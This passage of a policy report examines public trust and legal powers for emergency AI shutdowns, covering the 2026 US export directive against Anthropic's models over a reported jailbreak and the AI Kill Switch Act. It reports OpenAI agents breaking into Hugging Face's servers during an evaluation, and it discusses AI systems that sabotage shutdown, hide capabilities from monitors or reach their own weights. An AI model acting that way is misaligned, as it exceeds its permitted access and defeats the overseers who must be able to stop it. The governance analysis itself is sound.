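A better test came when one government lost trust suddenly. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family about 260 miles during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues (2020), who were already surveying more than 40,000 people regularly, found that confidence in the government fell in England straight after the news, while confidence in the separate Scottish and Welsh governments showed no similar drop. The scandal therefore probably caused the fall. An AI shutdown could cause a similar scandal if the defence ministry kept using a model that hospitals had to give up.

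Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021, asking how far they felt able to keep up with Covid restrictions. Fatigue rose with time and with the severity of the rules, and it fell when deaths rose. Among people surveyed repeatedly over several months, growing fatigue went along with more support for protests and more belief in conspiracies. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, although something else could have caused both the fatigue and the discontent. The finding about deaths is the most worrying for AI, because people put up with restrictions more easily when the daily news made the danger plain, and a government that stops an AI system early will have no such figures to show.

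Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries about how readily they would trade civil liberties for safety during the pandemic. Many were willing to give up some rights to improve public health, and those more exposed to the disease were more willing, though this link is only a correlation. Willingness declined as the pandemic went on, then levelled off. The researchers also ran experiments that randomly varied what respondents read, and this changed their answers. If information changes opinion this easily, a government that controls the information about an AI system has considerable influence over how much liberty the public will give up.

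### What partisan division did

In the United States, attitudes to the virus soon followed party lines. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day and found that counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 did 14% less physical distancing between March and May 2020 than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The counties differed in many other ways, and the researchers could adjust for only some of them.

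Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) matched about 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration records. Republican and Democratic voters had similar rates of excess deaths (deaths above the expected number) until Covid-19 vaccines were open to all adults. After that, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans. The timing suggests that differences in vaccination contributed to the gap, but the researchers did not know who had been vaccinated.

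Experiments show more directly that politicians can cause such divisions. Alexandra Flores and colleagues (2022) presented 12,955 people in seven countries with the same pandemic policies and varied who was said to have proposed them. Respondents preferred policies from their own side, whether or not they would otherwise have liked the content. Policies from a coalition of both parties, or from experts outside politics, won wider support. Respondents gave up nothing by answering a survey, so the effect on behaviour may be smaller.

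### Iraq and the cost of a false claim

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready to use within 45 minutes of an order. The following February, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council and described mobile weapons laboratories. The account of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had lied. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had got rid of its stockpiles years earlier.

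Powell had published a good deal of evidence that UN inspectors could test but his audience could not. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003, found no stockpiles and asked for more time. The United States and its allies invaded before they had finished. The inspectors could not prove that nothing was hidden, and a company accused of losing control of a model would have the same trouble proving that no copy exists outside its control.

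By 2005, about half of Americans told Gallup that the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons. The damage to trust showed again in August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle and lost by 285 votes to 272. He had told members that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. Iraq was not the only reason he lost, since some opponents doubted that air strikes would help. But this time the weapons were real, and UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin the next month.

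### The year 2000 and prevention that looked like a false alarm

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several years, and by most estimates at least $300 billion, finding and fixing the fault. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived. An American system for processing spy satellite images failed for some hours, and a British hospital laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

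Many people concluded that the danger from the Y2K bug had been a myth. Sceptics reasonably pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had started late or spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders answered that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for everyone. The Cato Institute, in its reply to Senator Sanders, lists Y2K among past technology fears. This seems unfair, since engineers who set the clocks on test machines forward to 2000 saw real failures, which they then fixed. But nobody can say how much of the spending was necessary.

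A successful AI shutdown will raise the same doubts about whether it was needed as the Y2K repairs did. The system's owner will say that it was about to stop by itself, and the hospitals it never reached will have no damage to report. Officials would need evidence equivalent to the failed Y2K tests of 1999, so they would have to keep the logs and a frozen copy of the model for others to establish later what it was doing. An order to delete the weights could destroy the best evidence that the order was justified.

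### Opinion on AI in late 2026

Americans were already worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

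The parties are further apart on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Still, AI has not divided people as cleanly as the virus did. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same forum on AI in September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

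Support for halting development depends heavily on the question:

- When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.
- Asked by the research firm Public First whether to pause or carry on, 48% of 2,064 adults chose a pause and 31% did not, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported.
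- Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, described Sanders's bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

A politician could cite any of these as what the public wants, but all of them concern future development, and someone who favours a pause may still object when their own clinic loses a tool it uses every day. Public fear is also not evidence that an emergency exists, so the Cato Institute is right that a spike in anxiety should not be enough to trigger emergency powers.

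More people worry about AI than trust those managing it. Labow found that only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports a November survey in which 33% had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest share for any group it covered. So when a president says that a model has escaped and its maker denies it, most of the public will at first doubt both. People may trust independent bodies more, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

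### The November outages and Senator Sanders's speech

In mid-November 2026, Americans had to judge a danger they could not check. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed, a fault in air traffic communications stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified National Security Agency network all had outages. Posts had been spreading online about a cyberattack planned for 17 November that would empty bank accounts and cut off the internet for three months, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). When the outages came, many users connected them. Some people in the US and Britain panic-bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

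Officials denied that there had been an attack, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress that a rush to fix flaws that AI tools had found had overloaded old systems. If so, AI was indirectly involved, although nobody had attacked. Outside experts were not satisfied. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *‘It’s not fine’*). The denials were also harder to believe because real intrusions were happening in the same weeks, including one into an unclassified CIA system (KSL, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

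In his Senate speech of 2 December, Sanders said the outages could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported. He also cited an OpenAI agent that had broken into Australia's healthcare system and the British prime minister's statement that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He told critics who called him an alarmist that they were asking the public to trust the honesty of the billionaires who own the AI companies.

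The polls give that answer some support. The outages were his weakest evidence, because two weeks earlier the companies and the government had attributed them to ordinary technical causes. News reports could also make the alarm seem greater than it was. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic had just announced it was "halting development" of its most advanced models, but Phillips reported a delay of at least six weeks before the company started training its next one.

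The charge that Sanders was crying wolf assumes that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Evidence from weather warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a record of more false warnings. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed coastal residents after two hurricanes and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they left. Both studies are observational and concern official warnings to seek safety. A senator's call for a law is different, because people can disagree with it and still obey a later police order. The greater risk is probably that people come to hear "AI emergency" as one party's slogan.

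No emergency declaration or new law followed in the days after the speech.

### Making a claim checkable within hours

Independent evaluators need access before a crisis, as the July intrusion showed. The weapons inspectors in Iraq had worked for almost four months before the 2003 invasion, and their results were more reliable than the intelligence. A government could arrange standing access for evaluators to the largest developers' logs and have at least two teams examine any claim of lost control. If the teams disagreed, the public should hear that too.

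Governments can show opposition leaders secret evidence at once, even when they cannot show it to the public. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy showed congressional leaders the evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba two hours before he spoke on television. Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright argued for an invasion instead of his blockade, but they did not dispute that the missiles were there. The experiment by Flores and colleagues suggests that an announcement by both parties would win wider support, and evidence from Canada gives this some support. Eric Merkley and colleagues (2020) found that no member of its federal parliament played down the virus on Twitter or in question time early in the pandemic, and that supporters of all parties followed distancing advice to a similar degree, though other national differences may explain part of that. Legislators also have to examine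 the evidence they are offered. Before the Iraq war, members of Congress could read a full classified assessment of the weapons, which included some agencies' doubts, but reportedly very few did.

A government that publishes its evidence can lose support at first. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared vague reassurance about a vaccine with frank accounts of its good or bad features. Frank accounts of the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered trust and did not increase uptake. The US government gave no reasons for an AI order it issued in June 2026. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, and courts have ways of handling secret evidence, but officials could nearly always name the system and the kind of harm, and say roughly how sure they are.

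Outsiders also need evidence they can compare with the claim. Early in 2022 the US government warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and many people who remembered Iraq doubted it. But commercial satellite companies were selling pictures of the Russian troops, and events would show within weeks whether the warning was right. Russia invaded on 24 February. Microsoft's account of its November outage was useful for similar reasons. Within four days the company had named a software fault from July, a change in traffic and a loss of spare capacity. Other engineers could assess this explanation, although they had to trust the company's data.

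A deadline would stop officials from promising evidence that never comes. Under international aviation rules, investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident. An emergency AI order would need a faster schedule, perhaps a short statement within 24 hours and the evaluators' first findings within a week. The order could lapse if either failed to appear. The Cato Institute wants a governor's emergency declaration to end unless the legislature approves it within about 14 days. Under the same limit, legislators would have about a week to study the findings before voting on an AI order. The 24-hour and one-week deadlines are guesses, since no government has tried this for AI, and short deadlines could force officials to publish before they understood what had happened.

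None of this helps if people cannot tell whether a message is real. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that a few cheap transmitters could send fake presidential alerts to most phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. Genuine systems can also send false messages. On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency warned everyone in the state of an incoming missile, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. The governor knew much earlier that the alert was false, but he later said that forgetting his Twitter password had delayed his own correction.

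A fake shutdown order could itself be an attack, for example if criminals impersonated a ministry to make a company switch off the AI that was defending hospitals. Companies can guard against this with little effort by exchanging cryptographic keys with the regulator in advance and calling it back on a known number. The public is harder to protect, because few people will check a digital signature. In early March 2022, Ukraine's government warned its people to expect a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering. When one appeared two weeks later, he quickly responded with a video of his own. The fake was crude, so the same approach may not work as well against a convincing one.

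Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians gained support by calling true scandal stories fake. This worked when the evidence was text and mostly failed when it was video, although they ran the experiments before convincing fake video was so easy to make. An AI company's logs are text, so a company could deny an escape by calling leaked logs a forgery. If companies had to send a digital fingerprint of their logs to an outside body every hour, evaluators could check within minutes whether anyone had altered the records since.

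## Powers that governments already have over AI systems, and their use in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest AI models. The Commerce Secretary did this by sending a letter under export control law, which restricts what Americans may send abroad. The government did not declare an emergency or ask Congress, and it published no evidence at the time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

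### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to vetted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5.21 that Friday evening, Anthropic received the letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice" (News Times, 2026), the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

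Lutnick did not describe the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but objected that the method was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry.

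An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had reported the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. The other company was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. A senior official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work.

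Anthropic later reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one attack demonstration that had worried officials. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government had some independent reason to worry. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that four days earlier the head of testing at Britain's AI Security Institute had described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

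On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

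### How the directive fares on the five questions

The trigger was unclear because Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about military intelligence, while officials spoke publicly about a jailbreak. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something new, and the second is merely whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first. The second is much broader, since nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, but Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. The government never said which test it was using.

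The Commerce Department both declared the danger and used the power. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that this kind of letter did not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but it did not publish one for Fable 5.

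The directive's scope was both too wide and too narrow. It shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem, but it let American criminals keep using the model. It became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and a company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans.

The directive had no end date, and Lutnick published no conditions for lifting it. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent him a letter asking what the conditions were and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). When the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another company facing similar controls could not learn from that statement what it would have to do to have them lifted.

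The directive does better at limiting the damage it could cause. Officials asked for a voluntary pause first, and nobody had to delete anything, so Anthropic could restore the models within a day. If officials honestly believed that the jailbreak was serious, stopping access for a few days while experts tested it was reasonable. Stopping access for more than two weeks without publishing a reason is much harder to justify.

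### The legal basis and the courts

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but had never used one so broadly.

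Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the model's weights, and in 2016 the bureau said that merely potential access to technology did not count. The government's best reply is "distillation", in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay counters that the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though people can, with effort, work out the code from the program.

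Rozenshtein finds the government's legal position more plausible, because some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, so its members evidently thought existing law did not cover it.

Courts had little chance to rule on the directive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on reviewing agencies, so a company that sues has to show that officials exceeded the statute or broke the Constitution, not just that their evidence was weak. Anthropic did not sue, and a company that needs a licence from an official has good reason not to. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a California firm whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on 23 June and called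 the harm "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to stop.

### Users with no vote

The directive was aimed at users abroad, who, unlike Americans, had no member of Congress to complain to. In early June Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that the White House told London there was "zero chance" of an exemption, though other reports say the British government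 denied asking for one.

The US government may reasonably answer that foreigners have no right to buy American technology, and that refusing to sell to them is not the same as ruling them. This seems right for a product that nobody abroad has used yet, but the argument is weaker when hospitals and companies already depend on the product and lose it overnight. Consulting every affected country would take too long, but the US government could have warned allied governments and exempted their safety testers. Chatham House argues that shutting out those testers left everyone with less evidence about the danger.

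The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported a European Commission spokesman's statement that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts backed by trade threats. A contract would give European users some standing to object, but an American company would still have to obey the US government.

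### Other American powers

Besides the Defense Production Act, a president has two broad powers that could affect an AI system. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the 2026 tariff case, which lets him block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A 2019 emergency declaration under the act, about foreign threats to communications technology, is still available. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is an even weaker basis than export law, because the 2019 order concerned imports and the statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The statute also gives little help against an American company running its own model for its own staff.

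The other power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close or take control of any facility for communication by wire, with compensation for the owner. Congress added wires in 1942, long before the internet, and no court has decided how far the power extends to data centres. It might let a president cut the connections of an AI system that was attacking hospitals, but not switch off its computers. Control must end within six months of the end of the war or threat. Both houses of Congress can vote to end it sooner without the president's signature, but that check is legally doubtful after *Chadha*.

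### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 reaches much further. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services, energy, money or communications. Ministers can make new rules under the Act only if a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen, the rules are urgently needed because existing law is too slow or too weak, and the rules are in proportion to the danger.

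Ministers can then make rules that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including seizing or destroying property. A senior minister can act alone if a formal order from the monarch would take too long, so a shutdown could be legal within hours. The rules cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and judges can strike them down. Parliament must approve the rules within seven days, and they expire after 30 days even if it does. Ministers can make new ones, but must repeat the whole process.

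Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, shared Mason's view that these controls put ministers off using the Act against Covid. But Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the virus did not qualify as an emergency under the Act because the government had known about it too early. Ministers instead made the first lockdown's rules under public health law, and the Commons did not vote on them until 39 days later.

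Rees-Mogg's reasoning would count against using the Act in an AI crisis, because people have predicted an AI disaster for years. The Act does not require a danger to be unexpected, but a government that feared a legal challenge might still look for another statute with fewer checks, and Britain has no equivalent of its public health law for software. The Act also does not apply abroad, so if the system was running in Virginia, ministers could block British access to it but could not turn it off.

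### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission could not enforce this until 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American directive. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission will usually want to evaluate the model and talk to its developer first, so this power is poorly suited to the first hours of an attack. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

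China has planned for AI emergencies more explicitly. Its national emergency plan, which the Communist Party and the government revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for. The plan mostly assigns responsibilities rather than creating powers, but the Cybersecurity Law already lets the central government approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident. Before that law existed, the authorities responded to the 2009 riots in Xinjiang by cutting most of the region's internet access for about ten months, and no independent court or opposition party could make them restore it.

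| Power | Does it reach a model still in internal use? | How fast? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Only access by foreign staff and transfers abroad | Hours | Commerce Department |
| US emergency economic powers | Only if foreigners have an interest | A day, after a declaration | President, or Congress over a veto |
| US wartime communications power | Perhaps its network connections | A day, after a proclamation | President, or Congress by a new law |
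| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, if it threatens serious damage | Hours | Ministers, Parliament or the courts; otherwise 30 days |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not | Probably weeks or months | Commission or EU courts |
| China's emergency and network powers | Yes, in practice | Hours | The authorities that imposed the measure |

### Enough power, or power without rules

Some officials concluded from the events of June that governments have the power they need. When asked how he would deal with a company that refused to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June, reportedly because the government asked. The president's executive order of 2 June had made early testing voluntary, but refusing looked much riskier after the letter to Anthropic.

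In June 2026 the government showed that it can stop a company from selling a model, which is different from stopping the model from running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later were running inside OpenAI's own research network. A ban on foreign customers would not have affected them, and it would not stop anyone who had already stolen a copy. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials cannot both quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped system, and that is still true.

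Rozenshtein concludes instead that the government has power without rules, and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic also says that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair statute. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but members of both parties also questioned Kessler's methods. He answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point that a detailed rule could be out of date within months, and that attackers might learn what to look for from a list of forbidden abilities.

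But rules about procedure can avoid both faults. For example, a one-week deadline for findings from Commerce's own testing centre would still have let the department act on that Friday evening. Anthropic says the centre called the safeguards extraordinarily strong after testing them. If the centre had reached that view in the first week, Fable 5 might have been back by 19 June. If it had found a serious weakness instead, Lutnick would have had a reason he could give to Congress and to the allies he had cut off.

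## Proposed laws for shutting down AI systems in an emergency

Lutnick used an export law to stop Fable 5 because Congress had never passed a law about dangerous AI systems. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London each drafted a power to shut down AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already recommended emergency powers over AI companies. In October Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, set out limits on American governors who might claim such powers.

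### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. According to their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order developers to do so.

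The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. News accounts of the version introduced on 23 July give the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties. The intrusion therefore probably explains the bill's timing more than its wording, although *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to it. The early drafting may also explain why the wording fits the incident so badly.

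The bill applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The revenue test leaves out a new company in its first year of sales, however capable its model. It would also leave out the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, though probably not the developer that licensed the model to that firm.

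The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. This would allow for computing getting cheaper, but it would also let the Secretary, who gives the orders, decide who has to obey them.

Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the draft makes offering a system to others part of its definition of the company, not of the technology, so a company that qualifies through its public model might also have to obey orders about an unreleased one. Congress could add a sentence to clarify whether the bill covers unreleased models.

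The bill would not cover people who steal a model or download a free one, since they would not be earning $500 million from it. Critics are right that this bill's kill switch could not stop copied weights. A shutdown order would still work on a model that only its developer runs, but a government would need other powers, such as ordinary search warrants, to deal with copies elsewhere.

### What counts as an incident

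The Secretary could give an order after finding that one of four things had happened:

1. Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
3. The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
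4. The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second requires any harm, so officials would not have to wait for the first damage, as they would under a trigger modelled on Ackerman's. The fourth is very broad. An AI sales assistant that began offering customers refunds to get better reviews would meet it, because it would be pursuing a goal nobody intended, and only the requirement that orders be proportionate would limit the response.

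A hostile administration could probably find an incident of this kind at any large developer. The order could also require the company to suspend specific accounts, including ones that the Secretary considers likely to break its terms of service. After a minor incident, an official could try to use this power to suspend the account of a newspaper or a campaign group. A judge would probably find such an order disproportionate, but the account might stay suspended until the ruling.

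The bill would still be harder to abuse than the export law that Lutnick used in June. The Secretary would have to identify a listed incident, the company would have to tell its users about the order, Congress would get a report, and a court could review the decision. But the bill would leave the export law in place, so an official who wanted to avoid these conditions could send another export letter, much as Michigan's officials turned to a different health statute in 2020. Congress could prevent this by making the new law the only way to shut down a domestic AI service in an emergency.

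The draft counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents were no longer part of a red-teaming exercise once they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI described the episode as an internal evaluation, so the incident might still be exempt. A better rule would exempt only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment, since a company has no good claim to privacy for a test in which its agents break into someone else's computers.

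### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order could stop short of a full shutdown. The draft requires the Secretary to consider, but not to adopt, rules with graduated steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending the system, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Having a backup or earlier version could be very important for a hospital.

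A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records so that a mistaken order could be reversed. It must also warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance, by inspection if necessary.

Some people worry that a mandatory kill switch would become a target for attackers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that under this bill the company would operate the switch, and the government would have no direct access to its servers. An attacker therefore could not turn off every model by seizing a single switch. Forging a shutdown order would be easier, unless companies had exchanged cryptographic keys with the department beforehand. The attacker may also be the model itself, and although the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, the draft does not require companies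 to rehearse a shutdown against a system that resists.

A company could petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as refused, giving the company a final decision to challenge in court. The draft does not appear to require a petition first, and it gives the company 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

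In April, that court refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and in September it upheld the designation. Five months would be a long time for a small company to go without its main product. The draft sets no deadline for the judges and does not specify how closely they must examine the evidence. It gives no right of review to customers, who may lose more from a shutdown than the company does.

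Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. They would require notice and a hearing, so a company could not be fined on the first night of an emergency. A company that sells $20 billion of AI services a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could in principle pay the larger fine and keep running its systems. A company would also face no penalty for a technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption is sensible for reporting errors, but it is strange that it would also cover a shutdown switch that does not work.

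Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately. The draft supports him, because it would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. He also expects the law to create a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and doing no more. That is possible, but the events of July do not show that companies were competing hard on safety without a law. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and its staff decided to let the run continue.

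The most serious gap is that an order has no expiry date and Congress never votes on it. The Secretary must report to Congress but has no deadline, and the public could not use freedom of information law to get nonpublic evidence submitted by a company. Even the National Emergencies Act, which has allowed emergencies to last for decades, makes the president renew each one every year.

The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which he or someone else would have to introduce it again. He will have more influence then, because Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected him to their fourth most senior post. According to Broadband Breakfast, he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. If that bill gave outside auditors access before a crisis, it might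 do more to make a shutdown order well founded than anything in H.R. 9917.

### The British amendments

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the rules that protect services such as hospitals, energy and water from cyberattack. In the spring of 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a power to shut down data centres and AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that he had the support of eleven MPs from several parties and of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, but that the government did not endorse the plan. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot stop a dangerous system on its own soil.

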